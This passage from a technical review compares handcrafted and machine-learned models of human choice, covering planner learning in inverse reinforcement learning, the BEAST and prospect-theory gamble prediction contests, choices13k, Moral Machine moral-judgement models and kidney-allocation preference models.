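| Neural planner, assumes softmax choices | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choices | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

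Both learned planners with an extra assumption did better on average than either fixed neural planner. The exact planner, which used a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network, did best by far with the six demonstrators that had no noise. It scored at least 87% with each of them, even though five were biased, but below 9% with two of the noisy demonstrators. A handcrafted model of the person may therefore be the best choice if it is only slightly wrong, but can be much worse than a learned model if it is badly wrong.

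The planner with neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start recovered almost nothing of value, yet it predicted demonstrators' actions best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the unbiased demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. This failure fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a planner and a reward can each be wrong and still give accurate predictions together. However, the experiment used no real people, and real people probably don't plan the same way across tasks.

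### What more data can and cannot fix

Past the crossover point, a flexible model predicts choices better than a handcrafted one. That may be enough if the only goal is to predict or imitate a person's choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that imitation does not require the inferred preferences to be the person's real ones.

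But to help the person, the program still has to decide which of their choices are mistakes, and more choices of the same kind neither settle this nor correct a wrong decision. If someone refuses bets because they misjudge coins, a program that assumes all systematic caution is a preference will only become more confident after a thousand refusals that the person dislikes betting. Some assumptions about error make predictions that data can refute, as the sure $100 showed. The untestable ones are about whether behaviour the model already predicts correctly reflects what the person wants or a mistake.

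### Other kinds of evidence

One reply is that a program can use more than choices. It could ask the person how likely the coin was to land on the losing side, or whether they would like to take back their refusal. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did something similar in a laboratory in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They paid people to report which standard rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

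A person's considered judgement is useful evidence that some of their choices are mistakes by their own standards, but only if we assume that it reflects their values better than their first choice did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. In other studies, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Statements are also behaviour. An anti-rational person who wants to lose money could also misreport their wants every time, so a program that uses statements has to assume that people are roughly honest and know what they want.

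Choices can reveal mistakes if the observer assumes something about a simpler case. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who has just seen three heads and prefers a lottery paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Before seeing any flips, the same person preferred the second lottery. If a dollar is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must mistakenly believe that tails is now more likely than heads. An observer who knows this can work out from their bets for fruit whether they prefer apples or oranges. But someone who simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads would make the same choices. Kőszegi and Rabin sensibly reject that explanation because it is odd and has to be invented after the fact, but the choices don't rule it out.

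A program might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice matching Bob's bet in a poker game, either to win money or to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps behind it differ. When she wants to win, she calculates the odds from the cards, and when she wants to flatter Bob, she judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer with access to those steps could tell the two motives apart, but only by assuming that the part of her brain that seems to estimate her chance of winning really does so.

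## Predicting choices between gambles, from small contests to large datasets

A program has to predict someone's choices before it can sort them into preferences and mistakes. Researchers have tested such predictions most thoroughly with gambles. A short list of prizes and probabilities describes a gamble completely, so a flexible model can get the same information as the person choosing. A computer can generate thousands of new gambles with one procedure. Psychologists and economists have studied these choices for more than 70 years, so there are many handcrafted models to compare.

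In most of these studies, the models predict what share of a group will pick one gamble over another. This is easier than predicting one person's choices from ten earlier ones, because averaging over many people removes much of the noise, though not all of it. If 60% of a population would pick a gamble, the expected number in a sample of 20 people is 12, but it will often be 10 or 14, and no model can predict that random variation. Researchers estimate this part of the error from the sample and leave it out when they calculate a model's completeness, which is the share of avoidable error that the model removes.

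### How BEAST works

The most successful handcrafted model in this field is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, used it as the baseline for a public prediction contest held in 2015. According to BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B when:

(EV(A) − EV(B)) + (S(A) − S(B)) + e > 0

EV is a gamble's expected value, which is its average payoff over many plays. S is the average payoff the person gets when they imagine playing the gamble a few times, and e is random noise. Each time they imagine playing, they use one of four methods:

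- They draw outcomes with their true probabilities.
- They treat all outcomes as equally likely.
- They expect the worst outcome of each gamble.
- They notice only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, so all gains count the same.

Suppose gamble A pays 10 shekels for sure, and gamble B pays 40 shekels with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing. B has an expected value of 12 shekels, so the first bracket is 10 − 12 = −2, which slightly favours B. The table leaves out noise and shows what happens if the person imagines playing only once. In the last row, every gain counts as 40, the full range of payoffs.

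| Method | Imagined payoff of A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | +10 (70% of the time) or −30 (30%) | 70% |
| Equally likely outcomes | +10 (50%) or −30 (50%) | 50% |
| Worst outcomes | +10 | 100% |
| Gain or loss only | +40 (70%) or 0 (30%) | 70% |

If the person uses the true probabilities half the time and each biased method a sixth of the time, they choose A about 72% of the time (0.5 × 0.70 + (0.50 + 1.00 + 0.70) / 6). Noise with a standard deviation of 5 shekels lowers this to 70%. Most such people would therefore take the sure 10 shekels, although B pays more on average.

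Imagining more plays can reverse the prediction. Someone who imagines three plays with the true probabilities will choose A only if the 40 shekels never come up, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time.

A computer predicts a group's choices by simulating many people who differ in how often they imagine playing, how noisy they are and how much they rely on the biased methods. Six adjustable numbers set the ranges of these differences. Four are enough for ordinary gambles, and the other two cover gambles with hidden probabilities and the effect of seeing the results of earlier choices.

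BEAST's main rival is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, people value each gamble separately:

V = π(p₁) × v(x₁) + π(p₂) × v(x₂) + …

Here v is the subjective value of a prize x, and π is the weight that people give to its probability p. Researchers fitted the theory's parameters to part of the data from a second contest, held in 2018. With those parameters, the theory gives A a value of 8.1 and B a value of 8.3, and a softmax rule turns this small difference into a 49% chance of choosing A.

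The two theories also explain caution differently. In prospect theory, someone may take the sure 10 shekels because 40 shekels are worth less than four times as much to them. In BEAST, 40 shekels are worth exactly four times as much as 10, and the person takes the sure amount because of how they imagine the outcomes. As with the refused coin bet, the right advice depends on which explanation is true.

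### The 2015 contest

The organisers of the 2015 contest published people's choices on 90 problems, each offering two gambles, and tested the entries on 60 new ones. Participants faced each problem 25 times in a row. They saw no results for the first five choices, then saw what both gambles had paid after each later choice. Entrants had to predict the share of people choosing a given gamble in each block of five choices. The training problems included versions of 14 known effects, such as loss aversion and the overweighting of rare events, so a model that captured only one of them would do badly.

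The score was the mean squared error, which researchers in this field usually multiply by 100. A score of 1 means predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a score of 4 means about 20.

BEAST scored 0.99 on the test problems. The winner scored 0.88 with a small modification of BEAST and no machine learning. In *DC44*, Cohen and Cohen describe a modified BEAST with the same test score. It had scored 0.58 on the training problems, so even this constrained model had partly fitted noise in the data. No model based on another psychological or economic theory, including prospect theory, reached the top ten.

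Bourgin and colleagues compared these scores with those of standard machine-learning methods on the same contest. They gave the methods either only the raw description of the gambles or features taken from BEAST, such as the difference between the gambles' average payoffs if all outcomes were equally likely.

| Method | Raw description | BEAST's features |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 7.39 | 1.81 |
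| Nearest neighbours (copies the most similar training problems) | 7.15 | 1.62 |
| Support vector machine (fits a smooth function) | 5.52 | 1.01 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 6.13 | 0.87 |

The features cut the error by a factor of four to seven, even though the algorithms were of the same kind and learned from the same choices. This is some of the clearest evidence that features matter most when data are scarce. But even with the features, only the random forest did better than BEAST. The four methods had to learn how to combine the features from 90 problems, whereas BEAST's designers had already specified most of the combination. Combining a random forest with BEAST's prediction lowered the score to 0.70.

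Bourgin and colleagues then tried to put the theory into a network's starting weights. They generated about 100,000 new problems from the contest's recipe, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions from the raw descriptions. They then trained it further on the contest's real choices, changing the weights in very small steps so that the network would keep most of what it had learned from BEAST. They call the result a cognitive model prior. The network trained this way scored 0.53, against 7.39 for one trained on the raw descriptions and real choices alone.

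Some of these differences may be luck. Researchers ran the machine-learning comparisons after the contest had published its test problems, and Bourgin and colleagues warn that people tend to tune models to a published test set without meaning to. They also drew random samples of 210 problems from a much larger dataset and found that BEAST's score varied widely between samples. With only 60 test problems, the difference between 0.88 and 0.87 means very little, though the difference between 7.39 and 0.99 is far too big to explain this way.

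### The 2018 contest

The second contest covered a wider range of gambles and provided more training data. Over both contests, 926 people made 694,500 choices on 270 problems. The organisers released 210 of these for training and kept 60 for the test. (Bourgin and colleagues mention 90 test problems, which does not fit the organisers' account.) Entrants had to submit working code before seeing any test problems, so nobody could tune a model to them.

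There were 20 entries. The only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. The top places were very close:

| Entry | Score | Uses machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, BEAST-GB | 0.57 | Yes |
| Second place, a modified BEAST | 0.59 | No |
| Third place, a modified BEAST | 0.61 | No |
| Organisers' random forest with BEAST's features | 0.68 | Yes |
| Organisers' updated BEAST | 0.71 | No |

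To check whether the winner was really better, the organisers drew 10,000 random sets of 60 problems from the test problems, with repeats allowed. The second-placed entry beat the winner in about 40% of them. Eleven entries were not significantly worse than the winner, and seven of those used no machine learning. All eleven, like the winner, used BEAST in some way. So the contest is strong evidence for including a good theory, but only weak evidence that adding machine learning improves on it.

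The organisers also calculated that the winner predicted choices in a new problem about as accurately as the average from an experiment with 24 participants would. The updated BEAST was about as accurate as the average of 18 or 19 participants. A network that Bourgin and colleagues pretrained on the updated BEAST later scored 0.48, 16% below the winner's score, but by then the test problems were public.

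In a separate part of the contest, entrants predicted the choices of particular people, which is closer to the assistant's task. The best entry had an error of 9.41, and the organisers' naive baseline, which in effect predicted that each person would choose as others had, had an error of 9.40. No entrant found a way to beat this baseline by using a person's other choices. Errors were much higher than for predictions of group averages because one person's choices vary far more.

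### From 90 problems to 13,000

The contests did not settle whether models that use theory win only because the datasets are small. To find out, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of choices on 13,006 problems generated by the 2015 contest's method. They recruited about 16 participants per problem online and paid each one 75 cents plus a tenth of their winnings on one randomly chosen problem. Other researchers have since questioned how well these choices represent people's behaviour elsewhere. Bourgin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different amounts of the data, with and without pretraining on BEAST's predictions.

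With 1% of the training problems, or about 100, pretraining lowered the error from 3.9 to 1.6. With 4%, or about 420, the pretrained network scored 1.38. That was already better than a random forest trained on all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, which scored 1.41. But the benefit of pretraining shrank quickly:

| Training problems | Reduction in error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 |
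| 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 10,400 | 0.002 |

With all the data, the two networks scored 0.945 and 0.947. By then, the network without pretraining had learned from real choices nearly everything useful that the pretrained network had learned from BEAST. The pretrained network still took less time to train.

Even with a dataset this large, the network benefited from a different restriction. The best version started with only a fraction of the possible connections, and weak ones were pruned throughout training. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and scored 0.91, while the best fully connected network had about 100,000 weights and scored worse, at 1.03. This restriction uses no psychology and lowers variance by making the network smaller. A dataset large enough that one particular theory no longer improves predictions may still be small enough for general restrictions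 to help.

### Which assumptions survive

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) later used the same data to study which psychological assumptions hold up when there is enough data to test them. They excluded problems with hidden probabilities or no feedback, leaving 9,831 problems, and then built a series of neural networks with fewer and fewer assumptions.

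The most restricted of these networks could learn any curve for the value of a prize but had to multiply that value by the prize's true probability, as in expected utility theory. A second could also learn any curve for the weight of a probability, as in prospect theory. A third could combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. The fourth had no restrictions and received both gambles together.

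Each time Peterson and colleagues removed an assumption, the network predicted choices better but needed more data. The biggest improvement came from letting the network process both gambles together. This counts against prospect theory, in which a gamble's value doesn't depend on the alternative. It also fits one of BEAST's central ideas, that people compare how the two gambles might turn out.

BEAST predicted choices better than every other model when data was scarce, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew. Two versions of prospect theory showed the same pattern. The modern version, which assumes people never prefer a gamble that is worse in every respect, did better on datasets the size of those from earlier experiments. The older version, which lacks this rule, did slightly better with thousands of problems. Researchers may have preferred the modern version partly because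 their datasets were small.

A network restricted to expected utility theory also needed a lot of data, about a quarter of the dataset or over 2,000 problems, to learn a better curve for the value of money than any of the classic handcrafted ones. The learned curve looked much like the classic ones. Each extra unit of money was worth less than the one before, and the curve had different shapes for gains and losses.

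### A theory built with the network's help

The unrestricted network predicted well but explained little, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which it differed most from a simpler theory. In many of these, one gamble was better than the other whatever happened, or likely losses competed with high uncertainty. They used these findings to design a new model, which they call a mixture of theories.

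The mixture has two curves for the value of money and two for the weight of probabilities. Small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. If one gamble is clearly better than the other, the model skips this step and predicts a fixed probability. After training, one value curve treated gains and losses alike, and the other showed loss aversion. One probability curve was a straight line, and the other gave extra weight to small probabilities. According to the fitted model, people behave roughly as the classic theories describe, but each theory fits only some situations.

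| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Network restricted to expected utility theory | 81.41% |
| Network restricted to prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

These percentages understate the differences between the models because they don't account for the size of each majority. The best model in the table correctly predicted the majority choice on only 34 more of the about 1,000 test problems than the worst. The mixture had slightly lower squared error than the unrestricted network and needed less data to achieve it.

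Peterson and colleagues also tried a more flexible model, in which the curves could change in any way from one pair of gambles to the next. The mixture is a special case of this model, yet the flexible model predicted choices less accurately than the mixture, even with around 9,000 training problems. The mixture's theoretical restrictions were therefore still reducing error at a dataset size where BEAST had fallen behind. But the researchers found these restrictions only by studying a network trained on thousands of problems, so a designer with 90 problems could not have found them this way.

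The mixture also helped predict individuals' choices. Peterson and colleagues fitted it to the group data, then adjusted it to each participant. Its average error on choices not used for fitting was 5.8, compared with 6.3 for a standard form of prospect theory adjusted in the same way.

### Theory as an input

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) concluded from the same choices that theory remains useful even when there are many data, although the 2021 results could suggest otherwise. Their team included four of the five researchers behind the 2021 study. They trained BEAST-GB, the winner of the 2018 contest, on the 9,831 problems.

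BEAST-GB uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors that the earlier trees left. It receives four groups of features. The first is the raw description of the gambles, and the second contains simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value. The third comes from the ideas behind BEAST. For the 10 and 40 shekels above, one of these features is the chance that B pays more minus the chance that A pays more, or 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The fourth is BEAST's own prediction, with the settings from the 2015 contest.

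BEAST-GB predicted better than the unrestricted network from 2021. Plonsky and colleagues took the network's scores from the earlier study instead of training it again, though they followed the same procedure for calculating errors. To find out where the advantage came from, they removed some of the features and retrained the model on 90% of the problems:

| Features removed | Error |
|---|---|
| BEAST's prediction | 0.856 |
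| Features from BEAST's ideas | 0.877 |
| Both | 0.915 |

Removing BEAST's prediction made the model much worse when it had little training data, but not significantly worse when it had all the data. Removing the features based on BEAST's ideas still made a significant difference with all the data. Removing both raised the error about 7% above the level reached by removing only the prediction. Even then, the model kept simple handcrafted comparisons, such as the difference in expected value.

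With all the data, features from BEAST still helped, but pretraining on BEAST no longer did. One possible reason is that pretraining only sets a network's starting weights, which enough real data can override, while a feature remains available throughout training. The learning method may also matter. Decision trees split the data on one feature at a time, so they need many splits to approximate a quantity such as the chance that B pays more than A. A neural network may learn such a quantity more easily, in which case some of the benefit of the features is specific to trees. Nobody has given BEAST's features to the 2021 network, which would help separate these explanations.

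The two studies are compatible if we distinguish a theory's ideas from its exact predictions. With its original settings, BEAST has a completeness of only 65.8% on these data. An adapted version refitted to the same data reaches 88.3%, about the same as the unrestricted network, and BEAST-GB reaches more than 92%. Other models eventually outperform the theory when it is used alone, because of its bias. BEAST-GB uses the theory as an input, so its trees can correct the theory's errors where the data contradict it and rely on it where data are sparse.

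This depends on having a good theory to start with. Some of the same researchers tried the method on simple games in which one player chooses whether to give a second player a say in both players' payoffs. They gave a random forest the predictions of seven simple strategies, such as maximising the joint payoff or minimising the difference between the players, and trained it on 120 games. Its predictions for the first player would have won an earlier prediction contest, scoring 0.69 against the winner's 0.74 (lower is better), but its predictions for the second player would only have tied for fifth. All four entries that did better used psychological ideas that were missing from the forest's features, and it could not learn them from 120 games.

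### When the theory predicts badly

A stricter test uses data on which BEAST fails. Plonsky and colleagues used 15 experiments, most of them with students in laboratories, that other researchers had collected to compare 53 behavioural models. The gambles were simpler, with at most two outcomes each and no feedback, and one often had a far higher expected value than the other. BEAST's completeness was only 36%. It gives a lot of weight to expected value, which people in many of these experiments paid little attention to.

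BEAST-GB still scored highest, at 94.8%. BEAST's prediction remained BEAST-GB's most important feature, even though it was often far from the observed share. BEAST tended to rank the problems roughly correctly by how many people choose a gamble (rank correlation 0.82), and the trees could correct the scale.

The best of the 53 behavioural models, a version of prospect theory, reached 93.8%. A model with far more adjustable parts did one percentage point better, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain was smaller when the models predicted the same people they had learned from. Prospect theory leaves little to improve on simple gambles like those for which Kahneman and Tversky designed it.

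This complicates a criticism that Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) make of their field in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations and the Potential Benefit*. They point out that entries based on prospect theory did badly in the 2015 contest, even with machine learning added, yet citations of the theory have kept rising. They doubt that anyone learns much from understanding a model that predicts poorly, even if its purpose is to help people understand choices rather than predict them. They suspect that researchers keep using the theory because they have spent years learning its methods and because reviewers favour papers that share their assumptions. They want journals to accept some papers on condition that their authors organise a prediction contest.

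Prospect theory and BEAST each do well on the kind of problem they were designed for. Prospect theory was meant to explain a few striking departures from rational choice, and BEAST was meant to predict a wide range of choices, including some with hidden probabilities and feedback. The contests tested this wide range, so they favoured BEAST. They are a reasonable test for anyone who needs to predict varied decisions, but weaker evidence about which theory to use for two simple gambles.

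### Predicting a new experiment

Plonsky and colleagues also tested how well BEAST-GB transfers to new experiments by training it on 14 of the 15 experiments and predicting the remaining one, repeating this for each experiment in turn. Average completeness was 85.3%, about ten points lower than when the model was also trained on other data from the same experiment. The standard deviation was 11 points, so predictions for some experiments were much worse than average.

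Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so a very simple way to predict choices in a new experiment is to look up what other people chose on the same problem elsewhere. This was possible in 762 cases. BEAST-GB had an error of 1.23 on them, and the lookup method's error was about 11% higher. None of the 53 behavioural models beat the lookup method.

A model can predict a choice better than earlier observations of the same choice because each observed share comes from only 15 to 122 people in these experiments, which makes it noisy. BEAST-GB also learns from hundreds of other problems, which averages out much of that noise. The simple method would probably improve if the earlier experiments had been larger. However, BEAST-GB had been trained on the same problems in these comparisons, and its error was higher, at 1.71, when it predicted whole experiments that also contained new problems.

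## Predicting moral judgements

Researchers who study gambles know in advance that people respond to prizes and probabilities, but those who study moral choices often don't know which properties of a situation matter. The largest test of structured models in this area uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries.

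*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15.2 million of these decisions. In each, an empty car was heading for one group of pedestrians and could avoid them only by swerving into another. The groups contained up to 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. In some dilemmas, one group was crossing legally and the other illegally.

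### A choice model with 22 weights

The structured model gives each side of the road a value:

v(side) = u₁ × l₁ + … + u₂₀ × l₂₀ + λ₁ × f₁ + λ₂ × f₂

Here l is the number of characters of one type on that side, and u is the utility of saving one of them. The other two terms represent moral principles that don't depend on who is there. f₁ is 1 if the car has to swerve to save that side, and f₂ is 1 if the people on that side are crossing illegally. The softmax rule turns the values of the two sides into a probability.

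The comparison model was a neural network with three layers of 32 units and over 3,000 weights. It received the same description of each dilemma as the choice model, in the form of 42 numbers. The choice model assumes that a girl is worth the same on either side of the road and that each extra girl adds the same amount, whereas the network had to learn any such regularities from the decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues trained both models on samples of different sizes and tested them on dilemmas outside the training data. The choice model predicted well from small samples and barely improved with larger ones. The network started poorly, kept improving and eventually overtook the choice model. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, the network pulled ahead somewhere above 100,000 decisions. The rough formula for the crossover point gave 59,600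 for models of about these sizes. That is the right order of magnitude, but the bias in that example was invented.

With all the data, the choice model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly and the network 76.8%. These averages are close, but the choice model made large errors on particular dilemmas. In one, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. In the earlier version, the choice model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman. The network predicted 80%, and the actual figure was 78%.

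### Scientific regret minimization

Researchers usually improve a model by examining the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, but those gaps include noise. With millions of different dilemmas, many of the largest gaps come from unusual data and not from a fault in the model. The largest came from a dilemma in which the car could hit a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, or swerve into a dog and three cats. The data show 649 answers, 99.4% of them in favour of killing the humans. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of answers were. Chance could not produce such a gap with 649 independent answers, so a recording error or one visitor answering many times seems more likely. A researcher who trusted this result might have added a principle that favours pets to the model.

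Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the small model with the network instead of with the data. The network had learned from many similar dilemmas and predicted 17% for this one. They call the method scientific regret minimization, because it penalises the small model only for errors that a better model could have avoided. It has four steps:

1. Train a flexible network on the whole dataset.
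2. Fit the small model to the same data, and list the dilemmas on which it disagrees most with the network.
3. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and name the principle that the small model lacks.
4. Add the principle as a feature, fit the model again, and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

The network is a better guide than the data only if it is accurate enough. If f is the true share of people who choose an option, g the small model's prediction and h the network's, the condition is:

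average of [2 × (f − g) × (h − f) + (h − f)²] < noise variance

Nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the dataset was large enough once the network predicted better than the choice model.

In the first round, many of the largest disagreements resembled the case of the pregnant woman and the cat. The choice model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in utility between a person and an animal. The model lacked a principle that people should come before animals, whoever is breaking the law. Another group of disagreements suggested a principle favouring the young over the old. The website's designers had built both contrasts into the dilemmas, along with four others (male or female, fat or fit, high or low status, and more or fewer lives), and Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the model.

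Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors versus other people, and then combined a contrast with the car's direction and the crossing signal.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Utilities of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the 22-weight model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
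| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling that no model could reach in practice, because the lookup uses the same decisions that it predicts.

The final choice model was as accurate as the network, but it had grown to about 210 weights, which are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, a man's utility is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333, but the model still strongly favours people because it has a separate weight of 1.034 for dilemmas that set humans against animals.

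An automatic search for features did worse than the hand-guided approach. Agrawal and colleagues started with 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way combinations of the original ones, and repeatedly discarded those that made no clear difference. Accuracy never rose above 75.9%, lower than the hand-guided model achieved after one round. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on every character in the dilemma, so the search would have needed combinations of at least 20 inputs to find it.

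This shows the value of having a person name the features, but the first round was easier than it looks, since anyone who had read the website's design could have included the six contrasts from the start. The later rounds are better evidence for the method because the designers had not deliberately varied most of the contrasts found in those rounds.

Agrawal and colleagues also gave the six contrasts to the network. This improved its predictions when it had little data but made almost no difference when it had a lot, presumably because it had already learned the contrasts on its own. Pretraining on BEAST showed the same pattern for gambles.

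### Checking the new principles on other people

A search through millions of decisions can turn up patterns peculiar to one dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered their predictions for three experiments with 2,086 people recruited online.

The first tested whether people deny criminals the priority they give to other humans over animals. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. In all 18 comparisons, they saved the criminal significantly less often than the other human, by 11% to 28%. When the car was heading for someone who was crossing legally, for instance, 65% saved a criminal and 89% saved an ordinary man.

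The second was about children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, people were more forgiving of a child crossing alone than of a child crossing with an adult. Agrawal and colleagues predicted a difference in four comparisons and none in eight others, and were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. However, the detailed results show the opposite difference. When the car was heading for an old woman, 81% saved a girl crossing illegally with an adult, and 73% saved a girl crossing illegally alone. Either the columns are mislabelled or the effect reversed, so this replication is doubtful.

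The third concerned dilemmas with no crossing signal. If the car was heading for someone people tend to favour, such as an athlete, participants treated that person as halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. They treated a large person in the same position almost like someone crossing illegally. All eight predictions held.

### Learning from eight answers per person

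The models so far predict what people in general will choose. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used Moral Machine data to predict each person's decisions from only eight of their earlier answers, a task close to the assistant's problem.

Their model has two kinds of structure. It first translates 24 facts about a dilemma, such as the number of old men, into 18 more abstract features, such as the number of old people. Each respondent's utility is a weighted sum of these features. The model then assumes that the respondent's weights resemble those of a group:

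wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

In words, person i's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average. The matrix Σ describes how much people's weights on each feature differ and which weights tend to go together, such as those for infants and pregnant women. It plays the same role as the correlations in Bose and colleagues' prior. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group's average, Σ and everyone's weights at the same time.

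Kim and colleagues drew on 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They trained the model on the first eight answers from groups of 4 to 128 people and tested it on the other five. They compared it with three simpler models, each of which lacked some of the structure:

| Model | Features | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | Abstract | Each person's, tied to the group |
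| Benchmark without a group | Abstract | Each person's, estimated separately |
| Benchmark without individuals | Abstract | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark without abstraction | Original characters | One set for everyone |

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the group grew, even though it still had only eight answers from each person. The benchmark that ignored the group did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over that benchmark to its use of the group, and its lead over the benchmark that treated everyone alike to its separate weights for each person. They plotted these margins but did not give figures for them. The study shows that each assumption helped a structured model, but it did not include a neural network, so it does not show that the model would beat a flexible one.

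They also tested the model against response times, which it had not been fitted to. In 22,451 judgements from 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. This suggests that its utilities reflect how hard people found the dilemmas.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Hospitals have to decide who gets a scarce kidney. Several studies have asked members of the public to choose between two hypothetical patients who differ in a few features, such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they have.

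In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they made such choices. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, some counted the features in each patient's favour, and some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum of the raw features cannot represent a threshold like this.

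Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model around these findings. It has two stages. An editing rule first converts each feature into a score, and the model then adds up the scores and compares the patients:

P(A over B) = σ([h₁(A) + … + hₖ(A)] − [h₁(B) + … + hₖ(B)])

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry rule, and each h is an editing rule that the model learns from one person's answers. A rule can be a straight line, a threshold or a curve that flattens out, but it cannot switch between rising and falling. One feature may also alter the rules for the others.

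They fitted the model separately to each of 55 people, with an average of about 383 answers per person in one study and 330 in the other. They used 70% of the answers for training. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews. The table gives average accuracy on the remaining answers:

| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Simulated |
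|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With a few hundred answers from each person, both structured models predicted real people's choices at least as well as the flexible ones, but the editing rules hardly improved on a plain weighted sum. The model with editing rules had a clear advantage on simulated decision-makers, whose rules it was designed to express. It also needed fewer answers to reach high accuracy, most clearly in the simulations.

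The editing rules may be more useful as a description. For one participant, the model was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%. The learned rules suggested that this person cared mainly about whether a patient had any dependents and how much they drank, and considered years of life gained only when there were no dependents. The participant could confirm or reject a claim this specific. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand such models or recognise themselves in them, and a good fit does not prove that someone thinks this way.

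### When people change their answers

All these models assume that a person's weights stay the same while they answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 participants in one study and 52 in another, and these answers later served as the data for the two-stage model.

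When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. They were less consistent in controversial cases. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. People departed from their own usual answer to this question 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six repeated questions.

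People's answers were least stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls are also the most informative about a person's weights. A softmax rule already predicts this instability, since someone with fixed weights who favours A with a probability of 86% will pick B 14% of the time. Instability of this kind slows learning, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

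A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people and 89% for models of a simulated person who followed a strict rule. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

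This comparison is weaker than it looks. The simulated person never made random errors, so ordinary noise could account for much of the difference between 80% and 89%. Also, each model used to compare different people was trained on all of a person's sessions, while each model used to compare a person with themselves was trained on only one. Training on less data makes the models noisier, which makes people look less consistent with themselves.

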